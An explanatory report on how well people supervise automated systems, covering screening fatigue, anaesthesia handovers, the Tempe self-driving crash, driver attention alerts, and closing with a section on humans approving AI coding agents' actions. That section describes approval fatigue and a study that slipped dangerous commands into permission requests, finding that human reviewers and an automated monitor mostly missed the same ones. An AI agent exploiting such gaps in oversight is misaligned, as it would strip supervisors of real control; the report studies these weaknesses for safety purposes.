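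Detection did not fall significantly during these sessions. The recall rate fell from 4.66% at the start to 3.24% by the 200th woman, and the average time per woman fell from 74 seconds to 55. In a programme that screens two million women a year, that difference in recall rates amounts to 28,400 unnecessary recalls.

Despite the size of the study, its estimate of the change in detection is imprecise. It implies that the odds of finding a cancer fell by about 8% over the course of 200 women, with a confidence interval from a 21% fall to a 3% rise.

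In Norway, *Does it matter for the radiologists' performance whether they read short or long batches* (Backmann, Larsen and colleagues, 2021) did find a decline in a similar analysis of 2.9 million readings by 148 radiologists. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that a radiologist marked as suspicious, fell from 88.6% at the tenth woman in a session to 85.9% at the 150th. By the 200th, radiologists were correctly marking 3.6 cancers per 1,000 readings, down about 10% from 4.0 at the tenth. This fall is close to the English estimate, so the two countries' results differ less than the studies' conclusions suggest.

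The Norwegian analysis counted a cancer as missed only if the other radiologist had marked it, so it left out cancers that both missed. Some radiologists may also have heard about suspicious cases in advance and read them first, so Backmann and colleagues excluded the first three women in each session.

The Norwegian decline, if real, came with fewer false alarms. Per 1,000 readings, radiologists marked about 0.3 fewer cancers and raised about 11 fewer false alarms at the 150th woman in a session than at the tenth. The second radiologist would have caught some of the missed cancers anyway. Programme managers who found this trade-off unacceptable could ask radiologists to flag possible cancers more readily late in a session, without shortening it.

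Neither study assigned people to long or short sessions, and readers who felt tired could stop, as screeners could in the airport study. The English researchers found the same fall in recalls when they compared only sessions of at least a given length, so the fall probably did not come from mixing different kinds of readers. People may still have stopped early on bad days.

Mammogram readers, like baggage screeners but unlike Mackworth's observers, can look again and must decide on every case. They also choose their own pace and breaks. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues recommend letting them continue for up to 200 women if they wish. Readers called back more healthy women for further tests after a break. This is good evidence against a compulsory 20-minute limit for mammogram readers, but weak evidence about someone who watches a live process, where a signal can disappear before anyone sees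 it and no one has to record a decision.

### The price of changing anaesthetists

Someone reading mammograms can stop to rest, but a patient under anaesthesia needs someone watching throughout. When one anaesthetist relieves another during an operation, the relieving anaesthetist must learn what has happened so far. The laboratory experiments on rest did not include this step.

*Tacit Handover, Overt Mishap* (Cooper and Kamdar, 2010) describes a case in which an anaesthetist was not told the plan for her patient. A drain had stuck in a man's spine, and his doctors planned to remove it under general anaesthesia. The five anaesthetists on duty that morning discussed the plan, but the operation was delayed until the evening, when a colleague who had missed the discussion offered to take the case. The head anaesthetist agreed and told her nothing more. She tried to pull the drain out while the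 patient was awake, and it broke, leaving a piece that a surgeon had to remove.

Zou, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Does intraoperative anesthesia handovers associated with adverse outcomes?*, reviewed 14 studies, 13 of them observational, with more than a million patients. In the pooled results, anesthesia handovers during surgery were associated with a 44% higher risk of death or serious complications and a 49% higher risk of death in hospital. Results varied between studies far more than chance would explain, so these averages are a poor guide to the effect at any one hospital.

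The largest study in the review covered 313,066 patients in Ontario, of whom 5,941 had a complete handover between anaesthetists. Within 30 days, 44% of the patients with a handover had died, returned to hospital or suffered a major complication, compared with 29% of the others. But operations with a handover averaged 321 minutes, against 199 for the rest. Adjusting for duration, existing illnesses and other differences reduced the gap to 6.8 percentage points (confidence interval 4.5 to 9.1). *Association Between Handover of Anesthesiology Care and 1-Year Mortality Among Adults* (2022) also found more deaths after handovers among 102,156 heart surgery patients in Ontario, at 30 days and at one year.

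Studies at other hospitals found little or no difference. O'Reilly-Shah, Melanson and colleagues (2019), in *Lack of association between intraoperative handoff of care and postoperative complications*, examined how factors such as the time of day affect the comparison. Across 12,111 operations, the odds of a complication were 5% higher after a change of senior anaesthetist, a difference that could easily have been due to chance.

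### Why the randomised trial found no harm

The HandiCAP trial in Germany assigned handovers at random to avoid comparing different kinds of operations. It enrolled 1,817 patients with serious illnesses who were having major surgery expected to last at least two hours. Half had a complete change of anaesthetist during the operation, and the rest kept the same one.

Within 30 days, 30% of the handover group and 33% of the comparison group had died, returned to hospital or suffered a serious complication. The confidence interval for the difference runs from a benefit of 6.8 percentage points to a harm of 1.9, which excludes even the lowest plausible estimate from Ontario, a harm of 4.5 points.

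One reason for the disagreement may be that complications cause handovers. Suppose a surgeon expects an operation to take three hours, but the patient bleeds heavily and it takes six. The anaesthetist's shift ends, a colleague takes over, and the records show a handover followed by a bad outcome. Adjusting for duration does not fully solve this problem, because it treats the operation like one that was always going to take six hours. Assigning handovers at random removes this bias.

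The trial also tested handovers under fairly good conditions. It excluded surgery at night and at weekends, according to a Rethinking Clinical Trials summary of a talk by the lead researcher, Melanie Meersch-Dini. The researchers told anaesthetists what information to pass on, but not how. In German hospitals, a senior anaesthetist supervises three or four operating rooms, so someone who knew the patient may have remained in charge after the handover. In Ontario, one physician typically looks after one patient. Some of the harm in the observational studies could therefore be real even if it did not appear in Germany.

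HandiCAP provides evidence that a planned daytime handover is unlikely to do serious harm. It provides less evidence about a rushed handover at two in the morning, when the person leaving is exhausted and relief might also do the most good.

Short breaks may give anaesthetists much of the rest that a complete handover does, with less loss of information, because the same person comes back and already knows most of the patient's history. In a study of 140,754 operations that Zou and colleagues include, complete handovers made no significant difference, while short breaks were associated with about 7% lower odds of death or a serious complication. Anaesthetists may take breaks mainly when an operation is going well, so this is only weak evidence that breaks help. A randomised trial of breaks would be more useful to employers than another observational study of handovers.

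### When the replacement notices the problem

A newcomer can also notice what the person leaving has stopped noticing. A 1982 study co-authored by Cooper, who later revisited it with Kamdar, raised this possibility. In 28 of the study's 1,089 reports of preventable errors and equipment failures in anaesthesia, a relieving anaesthetist discovered a problem, while in 10 the relief had contributed to one.

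The ratio of nearly three to one may not hold elsewhere. In preliminary results from one hospital, changes of staff caused as many incidents as they revealed. The reports also depend on what people noticed and remembered. A newcomer who finds a disconnected tube knows that the change of staff helped, but staff may not realise that a later mistake came from something left unsaid at the handover.

According to IHPI (2018), a health policy institute at the University of Michigan, the patient-safety specialists James Bagian and Douglas Paull argued in an editorial that a handover could work almost like a built-in second opinion. If so, the order matters, because a newcomer who hears "everything is stable" before looking at the monitors may inherit the other person's mistake. Cooper and Kamdar ask whether the incoming person should start by reviewing a list and asking questions, rather than by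 hearing the outgoing person's report. An employer could go further and have the newcomer check the patient or process independently before the two compare findings.

### AI as an independent check in breast screening

A second human reader provides a baseline for judging AI. In *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, the first readers of 99,013 mammograms found 616 cancers. Second readers who could not see the first reader's decision found another 82 but added 612 recalls, about seven and a half for each extra cancer.

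*Is single reading with computer-aided detection (CAD) as good as double reading* describes a 2008 British trial, led by Gilbert, that compared two readers with one reader aided by an older program. Both arrangements found about 7 cancers per 1,000 women, but the recall rate was 3.9% with the program and 3.4% with two readers.

Current AI has done better. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann and colleagues, 2025) reports on the German PRAIM study, which followed 463,094 women at 12 screening sites. Radiologists used AI for 260,739 of them. The software labelled mammograms that it classified as clearly normal and also provided a "safety net". If a radiologist read a mammogram as normal but the AI rated it highly suspicious, an alert marked the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to look again.

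The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard double reading or to screening with AI. In the AI group, the software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could see the score, and the software marked suspicious areas on the higher-risk mammograms. Hernström and colleagues reported the detection results in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2025.

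| Study | Screening | Cancers found per 1,000 women | Recalls per 1,000 women |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRAIM | Two readers | 5.7 | 38.3 |
| PRAIM | Two readers with AI | 6.7 | 37.4 |
| MASAI | Two readers | 5.0 | 19 |
| MASAI | One or two readers with AI | 6.4 | 21 |

PRAIM's safety net keeps the human reading first, because the alert appears only after the radiologist has reached a decision. It appeared for 3,959 mammograms, or 1.5% of those read with AI. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of these alerts, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. For each cancer diagnosed, there were about 19 alerts and fewer than three recalls. The other reader might have found some of these cancers without the alert, so the comparison with a second human reader is only approximate.

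The label for normal mammograms lacks this advantage because radiologists could see it before reading, and it may have encouraged them to look less carefully. PRAIM measured the two functions together, so the overall rise in detection cannot be attributed to the safety net alone. Radiologists also chose when to use the AI, so the researchers had to adjust for differences between the groups. The study did not count cancers that appeared between screening rounds, so it cannot show how many correct alerts radiologists dismissed.

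MASAI is stronger evidence on both points, because it was randomised and followed the women for two years. Gommers and colleagues reported the results in *The Lancet* in 2026. Cancers appeared between screenings in 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the comparison group. The difference was not statistically significant, but the result met the trial's standard for showing that AI screening was no worse. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and in both groups 98.5% of women without cancer avoided a false alarm. Radiologists did 44% fewer readings in the AI group.

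AI screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, while cancers diagnosed between screenings fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000. Most of the extra cancers would therefore not have caused symptoms within two years. Finding them early may save lives, but some might never have caused harm. Later screening rounds should help show how many would have.

MASAI tested the whole arrangement, in which the radiologists' judgement is not independent of the software's. Sorting by risk gathers many of the cancers into a small group of mammograms. The experiments on prevalence suggest that radiologists would be more willing to recall women from that group and less willing to recall the rest, whose mammograms have only one reader. The trial's results show that the gains outweighed any such losses, but not what would happen if the software failed gradually, as it did in the heart-sound experiment. A hospital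 that wants protection against gradual failure has more reason to choose a safety net, or to have radiologists record a first reading before they see the score.

### Colonoscopy after AI

A reliable aid may also make people worse at working without it. During a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) examined colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres, comparing 795 from the three months before the centres began using AI to highlight possible growths with 648 from the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

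The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience does not explain the result. The result would fit the model in which people lose skill as their aids improve, but three months is a short time for such experienced doctors to lose skill. They may instead have come to rely on the highlighting and searched less actively without it. This form of complacency might pass sooner than a loss of skill.

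The result could also have other causes. The detection rate depends on how many patients have adenomas, and the patients seen before and after AI was introduced were different. Critics noted that the workload had also risen. The number of colonoscopies in the data, including those done with AI, rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, so doctors may have been more tired or hurried. A comparison group of centres that never introduced AI would have helped to separate these explanations, but the study had none.

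Gan and Gan, writing in September 2026, still call the study the closest observation of the problem. A better test would randomly assign some doctors to scheduled days without AI, then compare all the doctors' unaided detection. It would also show whether this form of adaptive automation preserves the ability to work without AI.

### Test samples in clinical laboratories

Clinical laboratories have long used a form of injected event. In proficiency testing, an outside organisation sends a laboratory samples whose correct results it knows, and staff analyse them alongside patients' samples. US rules require this for many tests, typically with five samples three times a year. Staff must treat the samples like any others and may repeat an analysis only if they would do so for a patient.

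But the samples usually arrive labelled as a test, so staff have good reason to take extra care. In a blind test, the organisers disguise the sample as one from a patient. This is harder to arrange because they must invent a patient and get the cooperation of whoever normally sends the samples.

Laboratories can perform much worse on samples they don't know are tests. Hansen, Caudill and Boone (1985), in *Crisis in Drug Testing*, sent disguised urine samples to 13 laboratories serving drug treatment programmes. For samples containing barbiturates, the laboratories' error rates ranged from 11% to 94%. The researchers concluded that laboratories take greater care with samples they know to be tests. The study is old and covers one kind of analysis, so its figures are a poor guide to laboratories today, but laboratories still have an incentive to do better on declared tests.

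Mammogram readers in England must take a declared test every year on a set of selected cases, but Taylor-Phillips and colleagues cite evidence that radiologists may perform very differently in experiments and in the clinic. A declared test can show whether someone can recognise a cancer or a drug, which is useful for deciding who needs training. To learn how often staff miss one during routine work, an employer needs test events that staff cannot tell from the rest of their work.

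## Transport and control rooms: accident reports, devices and rules in service

Hospitals can count many of the cancers their readers miss, but serious failures in transport are too rare for that. Vehicles carry recorders, though, so investigators can sometimes reconstruct a single miss second by second. In March 2018 an Uber test car that was driving itself killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash, and its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), combines data from the car's sensors with video of the operator in the driver's seat.

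### The last six seconds in Tempe

| Seconds before impact | Car | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Travels at about 44 mph | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Radar detects the pedestrian and classes her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Software switches between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other" | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Software recognises an emergency and holds back braking | Still looking down |
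| 1 | Still holding back braking | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Travels at 39 mph | Starts to steer left |

The car's software tracked the pedestrian for more than five seconds without correctly predicting her path. Each time it changed its classification of her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was moving across the road. Its designers had also not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

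When the software finally recognised the danger, it suppressed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The delay was meant to give the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the car did not alert her when the delay began. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent a collision, not merely to make one less severe.

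This design relied on the operator to respond in an emergency. The street lighting was good enough for her to see the pedestrian, and nothing blocked her view. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react in time to prevent the crash.

### Why the operator was not watching

The operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the drive. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she had put the phone. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes.

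The NTSB ruled out fatigue. The operator had had a chance to sleep for seven hours the night before and had been driving for only about 45 minutes. A vigilance decrement, in which attention declines over time, is also a poor explanation. The stream started before the car reached a public road, and her longest look away, 26.5 seconds, came about 15 minutes into the drive.

Complacency is a better explanation. The Uber operator had completed the same 11-mile loop 73 times with the automation on, and the company's cars had driven it about 50,000 times in all. Monotony may also have contributed. Chong and Baldwin describe a simulator experiment by Körber and colleagues in which people monitoring an automated car reported more mind-wandering towards the end. Their pupils also shrank, which is a sign of falling arousal.

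However, complacency does not fully explain why the operator was watching television at work. Uber prohibited phones at the wheel and could dismiss operators for using them. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 operators breaking the rule and dismissed nine of them. More operators probably broke it, because supervisors usually checked the cabin video only after someone had reported a problem. The NTSB found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's video before the crash.

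### Which of the methods were in place

Uber stopped testing after the crash and resumed in December 2018 with different rules.

| Protection | At the time of the crash | After testing resumed |
|---|---|---|
| Injected events | Dummy pedestrians on a closed training course | Further training in distraction and emergencies |
| Limited watches | Compulsory break after 4.5 hours of driving | Compulsory break after 2 hours, with a limit of 4 hours per shift in the driver's seat |
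| Adaptive automation | Manual driving when the automation disengaged | No scheduled manual driving described |
| Second person | None since autumn 2017 | A second operator in the passenger seat |
| Event alert | Volvo's warning and emergency braking inactive | Both active, with no delay in Uber's own braking |
| Attention alert | A camera that only recorded | A camera that sounds a chime and notifies a supervisor |

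Shorter watches would probably have made little difference, since the operator was distracted from the start. A brief spell of manual driving also had no visible lasting effect. About 19 minutes before the crash, the car signalled that its automation was disengaging. She took control three seconds later and switched the automation back on after about ten seconds. In simulators, ten minutes of manual work improved monitoring, so this episode was far too short to test adaptive automation.

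Until autumn 2017, each car carried two people, the second of whom recorded unusual events on a laptop. Uber then gave the driver a tablet for this task, which allowed it to run more cars with the same staff. Other companies, including General Motors' Cruise, used two operators, according to Fortune (2019). The second person was not a full-time lookout, but a colleague's presence makes it harder for a driver to watch television. The NTSB likewise describes the second operator as a reminder of the driver's responsibilities and another chance to notice a hazard.

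A working attention alert could also have intervened many times before the crash. At Fort Bliss, occasional visits from an officer had greatly improved detection. Uber already had the camera, but supervisors rarely looked at its recordings, so operators received little similar oversight or correction.

The evidence is strongest for Volvo's emergency braking. The production car had a system that warned of collisions and could brake for pedestrians. Uber's automation deactivated it because the two sets of radar might interfere and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in the pedestrian's movement. Its system braked 1.4 seconds before the original moment of impact, which avoided a collision in 17 of the simulations and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

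Those simulations assumed ideal sensors, and the car was travelling at about the top speed at which the system could respond to pedestrians. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, recreated the situation on a track with a dummy and a standard Volvo. The Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

Volvo's warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact. The operator had taken three seconds to respond to the earlier disengagement alert, although that was not an emergency. If she had taken as long to respond to Volvo's warning, only the automatic braking would have helped. After the crash, Uber and Volvo resolved the technical conflict so that the two systems could run together.

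### From test drivers to remote helpers

Many companies have since removed the safety driver from their vehicles. Salvador (2026), in *Driverless taxis still need workers, and that may shape robotaxi economics*, cites an International Energy Agency estimate that the world's commercial robotaxi fleet reached about 8,000 vehicles during 2025. By March 2026, passengers could pay for rides without a safety driver in more than 20 cities. US regulators are also clearing the way for robotaxis without steering wheels (ABC News, *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels*, 2026), in which nobody on board could take over the steering.

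People still help driverless vehicles remotely. In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies about this work. The companies, including the driverless truck company Aurora (2026), gave different accounts of how they keep remote staff fit for duty.

| Company | Working time and breaks | Protection against distraction |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | 12-hour shifts, with breaks away from the workstation | Limits on personal devices and irrelevant conversation |
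| May Mobility | A 10-minute break for every 75 minutes worked, plus lunch | Phones out of reach and no video streaming on workstations |
| Tesla | Typically 7.5 hours of active work, with two 15-minute breaks and lunch | Software that detects inattention |
| Waymo | Typically nine-hour shifts, with freedom to log out when tired | No personal devices on the operations floor |

These schedules are much longer than the 20-minute sessions of European baggage screeners, but the work is different. Waymo says in its reply that its agents respond to requests from cars rather than watching for something to go wrong. When a car meets an ambiguous situation, it sends a request. An agent answers, usually within seconds, and then waits for the next request, which can come from any car. Agents can suggest a path, but the car decides whether to follow it. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of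 remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that about 70 agents are on duty at any time for some 3,000 robotaxis, or one for every 43 cars, too many for one person to watch continuously.

This arrangement avoids most of the vigilance problem by giving up human monitoring. It works only if the car detects when it needs help. In Tempe, the software did not recognise an emergency until 1.2 seconds before impact, so a remote helper who waited for a request could not have prevented the death. Protecting against such failures requires better driving software or another automatic system that does not make the same mistake. Over its first 127 million miles without a driver, Waymo reports 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers had in the same areas. This is evidence that a car can be safe without constant human monitoring, but it does not show that other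 companies' cars are safe.

Remote agents can introduce errors of their own. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* describes how a Waymo car passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after a remote agent gave it incorrect information. The companies had assured the senator that their cars would reject unsafe advice, but in this case the agent's error contributed to the car's failure to avoid an illegal manoeuvre.

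No federal standards govern the work of remote staff, and none of the seven companies would disclose how often they intervene, so outsiders cannot calculate an error rate per request. Companies could measure the rate themselves. Waymo, for example, already trains agents with replays of real events, so it could add some replays to the live queue and check the agents' answers, as airports do with artificial threats.

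### Attention alerts on trains and ships

Train drivers have worked with attention alerts for generations. The simplest is a dead man's pedal, which applies the brakes if the driver stops pressing it. But an unconscious driver can still hold the pedal down, as happened in 2003 near Waterfall, south of Sydney, when a driver had a heart attack at the controls and the weight of his legs kept the pedal in position. The train derailed on a curve at high speed, killing him and six passengers.

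An alerter requires repeated action instead of constant pressure. Under US federal rules, its timer restarts when the engineer presses a reset button or uses certain controls, such as the throttle or horn. Otherwise, the alerter gives a visual warning, then an audible one, and finally stops the train. At 20 mph or more, the interval in seconds is about 2,400 divided by the speed in miles per hour, or 40 seconds at 60 mph. At any of these speeds, the train covers about two-thirds of a mile before the timer runs out.

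An alerter can therefore stop a train whose engineer has collapsed. It is much weaker against distraction, because pressing the button can become a habit that an engineer can carry out while reading a text message instead of watching the track. In 2008 a commuter train in Chatsworth, California, passed a red signal while its engineer was texting and hit a freight train, killing 25 people. Congress then required many railways to install positive train control, which monitors the hazard itself and can stop a train that is about to pass a red signal, even if the engineer is still responding to the alerter by habit.

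Ships use a similar timer called a bridge navigational watch alarm. The International Maritime Organization's 2002 standard lets the crew set an interval of 3 to 12 minutes. When the interval ends, a light flashes on the bridge. If the officer on watch does not respond within 15 seconds, an alarm sounds on the bridge. After another 15 seconds without a response, an alarm sounds in the quarters of the captain or another officer. A further alarm then calls more of the crew.

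Unlike another alarm on the bridge, this escalation brings in someone who may be awake and sober. But a ship at 15 knots travels three nautical miles in those 12 minutes, enough to reach the shore from many coastal routes. Some versions also restart the timer when they detect movement, which shows that someone is present but not that they are keeping a lookout.

The crew can also leave the alarm off. The cargo ship *Lysblink Seaways* ran aground in Scotland in 2015 after the officer on watch had been drinking. The UK's Marine Accident Investigation Branch found that nobody had switched on the watch alarm. A device is not fully independent of the supervisor if the supervisor has to switch it on.

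### Cameras that watch the driver

Many partly automated cars have used the steering wheel to check the driver's attention. A sensor detects touch or a slight turning force, and the car shows a message if it finds neither for some time. If the driver ignores the message, the car adds sounds and may eventually slow down or disable the automation. A hand on the wheel is easy to measure, but a driver can keep one there while looking at a phone.

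The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organisation funded by insurers, published a field study of these reminders in 2024. Fourteen people each drove a Tesla with Autopilot for about a month. Together they covered about 12,000 miles with Autopilot on and received 3,858 attention warnings, about one every three miles. In roughly half the cases, the driver already had a hand on the wheel but was not turning it enough for the sensor to detect it. Drivers usually nudged the wheel within about three seconds of a warning.

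The number of warnings that escalated fell by 64% between the first week and the last, as drivers became better at satisfying the system. But as they learned the pattern, they also looked away more, took their hands off the wheel more and did more things other than driving around the time of the warnings. The study had no comparison group without reminders, so it cannot show whether attention would have been even worse without them.

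A camera that tracks the driver's eyes is harder to fool by nudging the steering wheel. EU rules have required drowsiness warnings in all new cars since July 2024. Distraction warnings became mandatory for new models in the same month, with July 2026 set as the date for all new cars. Above 50 km/h, the system must warn a driver who has looked towards a defined area, such as the lap, for 3.5 seconds.

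In the Tempe video, the operator's last look down lasted about five seconds, so a warning at this 3.5-second threshold would have come about 2.5 seconds before impact, around the same time as Volvo's collision warning. That might have been too late. In the final three minutes, only seven of her 23 downward looks lasted three seconds or more, so most would not have triggered a warning.

A system that adds up brief looks away from the road would have detected the pattern much sooner. Euro NCAP, the European car-safety rating programme, has tested whether systems respond when such looks total 10 seconds within a 30-second period. The Tempe operator looked down for about a third of the time on average, so such a warning could have sounded repeatedly before the pedestrian appeared, though nobody knows whether she would have put the phone away. Uber later added reports to a supervisor, which give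 an operator a stronger reason to put the phone away than a chime that only the operator hears.

US regulators have relied more on investigations and recalls. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars to strengthen Autopilot's attention reminders through a software update. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an inquiry into the update four months later, after further crashes in cars that had received it. In March 2024 the IIHS published its first ratings of safeguards in partly automated cars. It rated 11 of 14 systems "poor", two "marginal" and one "acceptable". As well as cameras, the criteria included how quickly warnings escalated and whether automation could run with safety features switched off, as it did in Tempe.

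Even a camera that tracked gaze perfectly could not show whether people understand what they see. The students who inspected circuit boards that a robot had already checked uncovered as much of each board as those working alone, but found fewer defects. A driver can likewise face the road while thinking about something else.

### Ground proximity warnings in aircraft

A ground proximity warning system measures danger directly and does not need to measure the pilots' attention. The original version used a radio altimeter, which measures the aircraft's height above the ground beneath it, and warned pilots if that height was falling dangerously fast. It could not detect a steep mountain ahead. Newer versions compare the aircraft's position with a map of terrain and can give pilots more time to climb.

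The US began requiring these systems in large airliners in the mid-1970s. By a widely quoted count, fatal accidents in which crews unknowingly flew large passenger aircraft into the ground fell from about 3.5 a year before the system was developed to about two a year by the mid-1970s. Air traffic was growing, so the risk per flight would have fallen by more. But air traffic controllers were also getting equipment that warned them of low-flying aircraft, and navigation and training were improving. The figures are consistent with a large benefit from the alarms, but they do not show how much of the improvement the alarms caused.

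A crew can still reject a correct warning. In 2012 a Sukhoi Superjet on a demonstration flight hit Mount Salak in Indonesia, killing all 45 people on board. The terrain warning had sounded 38 seconds before impact, but the captain assumed that the system's map was faulty, and the crew switched it off. Indonesian investigators concluded that the pilots could have avoided the mountain if they had responded within 24 seconds of the first warning. The alarm detected the hazard independently, but the response depended on the crew's judgement. Automatic emergency braking removes that dependence, but it brakes for some false alarms.

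After the crash, Uber removed the one-second delay and reported no increase in hard braking for nonexistent hazards, which suggests that this drawback is sometimes minor. But Uber was then testing at no more than 25 mph. The result might not hold at 45 mph, the maximum test speed before the crash, when unnecessary hard braking could surprise a driver behind.

### Minimum shifts and recent landings

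Some rules require employers to give supervisors regular work, whether or not the automation needs help. Gan and Gan describe such rules in the US for nuclear reactor operators and airline pilots. To remain active, a licensed reactor operator must perform the job on at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every quarter. An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before returning to normal duty.

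That minimum averages less than five hours a week. Much of it may also pass without an emergency, so it keeps operators familiar with the plant but gives them little practice in dealing with failures. The rules separately require operators to practise specified abnormal events every year, on a simulator where necessary, and to take an annual operating test. These exercises resemble injected events, except that operators know they are in training. They can preserve the skill to handle a failure, but they do not measure how soon an operator would notice one on a quiet night.

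Airline pilots must have made at least three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the past 90 days, but they can meet this rule and still leave most of each flight to the automation. Gan and Gan cite simulator evidence that airline pilots retain the physical skill of controlling an aircraft better than the mental skills needed for manual flight, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position. The rule may therefore do least to maintain the mental skills, which fade faster.

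Recent practice seems to matter. Gan and Gan describe a study of 126 randomly selected airline pilots in which recent flying predicted performance on a manual approach better than total experience did. This does not prove that practice made the pilots better, because those who fly by hand more often may have been more skilled or more interested in it to begin with.

In 2013, after seeing an increase in manual handling errors, the Federal Aviation Administration, the US aviation regulator, encouraged airlines to include more manual flying in normal operations and training. Three years later, according to Gan and Gan, the Inspector General of the Department of Transportation found that the regulator had no way to ensure that pilots who had learned to supervise automation could still fly well by hand. The regulator also had limited means of finding out how often pilots flew by hand, so it could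 not tell whether they were following its advice or whether the advice had worked.

### What accidents cannot settle

After a crash, investigators know which few seconds of video matter, but supervisors could not have known this beforehand. The Tempe operator looked away for 26.5 seconds on the same road one lap before the crash, and nothing happened. Uber had rewarded her for overall performance in the last quarter of 2017. Her distraction is obvious in the video, but a supervisor with hundreds of hours of uneventful recordings might not have found it in time.

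Accident reports also rarely include a denominator. If other operators watched their phones just as often without crashing, the risk per distracted mile was lower than the Tempe case suggests. About 50,000 trips around an 11.2-mile loop make 560,000 miles, and one death in that distance is statistically compatible with a long-run rate anywhere from one per 100,000 miles to one per 22 million. The loop was chosen because someone died there, which biases even this range towards higher risk.

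Driving research does not readily fill the gap. Cabrall, Happee and de Winter (2016), in *From Mackworth's clock to the open road*, found that only 28% of the driving-vigilance tasks they reviewed took place on real roads. For only 21% was there a reported rate of the signals that drivers had to detect. Without that rate, an experiment is hard to compare with a job in which serious failures might be months apart.

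Most accidents also have several causes. The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automation as the probable cause in Tempe. It also blamed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and supervision of operators, its lack of measures against complacency, the pedestrian's behaviour and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. Before resuming testing, Uber brought back the second operator, installed the new camera, restored Volvo's braking, rewrote its software and cut its top test speed. Because Uber made all these changes before it resumed, a safer record afterwards could not show which of them had reduced the risk.

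Volvo's simulation partly avoids this problem because it could add emergency braking and leave the rest of the crash unchanged. There is no equivalent calculation for a second operator or an attention alert. Each might have stopped the first operator from watching television long before the car reached the pedestrian, or she might have learned to ignore it.

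## People supervising AI agents: field studies, usage records and proposals

An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to work through a task in many steps, such as editing files, running commands and checking the results, with little human direction. Its supervisor can be as distracted as the Tempe operator. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of AI for *Looks Fine to Me*, and one described scrolling through YouTube while a coding agent worked.

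In late 2026, people supervise agents in three main ways. They approve an agent's actions one at a time, review its finished work, or handle suspicious cases that an AI monitor passes to them.

| Work | Difference from a radar watch | Earlier findings most likely to apply |
|---|---|---|
| Approving actions | Each request waits for an answer, and the user has to decide | Low prevalence, automation complacency |
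| Reviewing finished work | The work stays available, but an error may not show until someone runs the right test | Automation complacency, loss of skill |
| Handling flagged cases | Nobody watches continuously, and staff see only what the monitor passes on | Correlated misses, alarm fatigue |

In all three kinds of work, supervisors are more like baggage screeners and mammogram readers than like Mackworth's participants, so time on watch may matter less.

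### Approval fatigue

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked users for permission before it ran commands or changed files. Users accepted 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026), which used the term "approval fatigue" for people no longer paying close attention to what they approve. By August the acceptance rate was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

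A high approval rate does not prove carelessness. If 97% of requests were harmless, a perfect supervisor would approve 97% of them. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposed, but this does not show that they read commands less carefully than plans, since people can reject a plan because they prefer another approach.

Users' settings show more clearly that they want fewer requests. By June 2026, 62% of users had either used a mode that skips permission checks or told the program to stop asking about shell commands. People also check less as they gain experience. New users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* puts the share at over 40% by about 750 sessions.

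Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to take part in a coding study to find out whether people would notice a dangerous request. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not for what. Once in each session, the researchers replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers refused it. Auto mode, an automated check that approves or blocks actions in the user's place, blocked 89% of the same commands. The published totals imply the following breakdown.

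| | Auto mode blocked the command | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Testers refused 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, so the testers' misses were correlated with auto mode's. If a tester had reviewed every command in addition to auto mode, detection would have risen only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

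Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people. The drop may be a vigilance decrement, or the testers who reached 50 requests may have been clicking quickly from the start. Anthropic did not report how often testers refused harmless requests, which would help show whether they had stopped reading or had become more reluctant to refuse.

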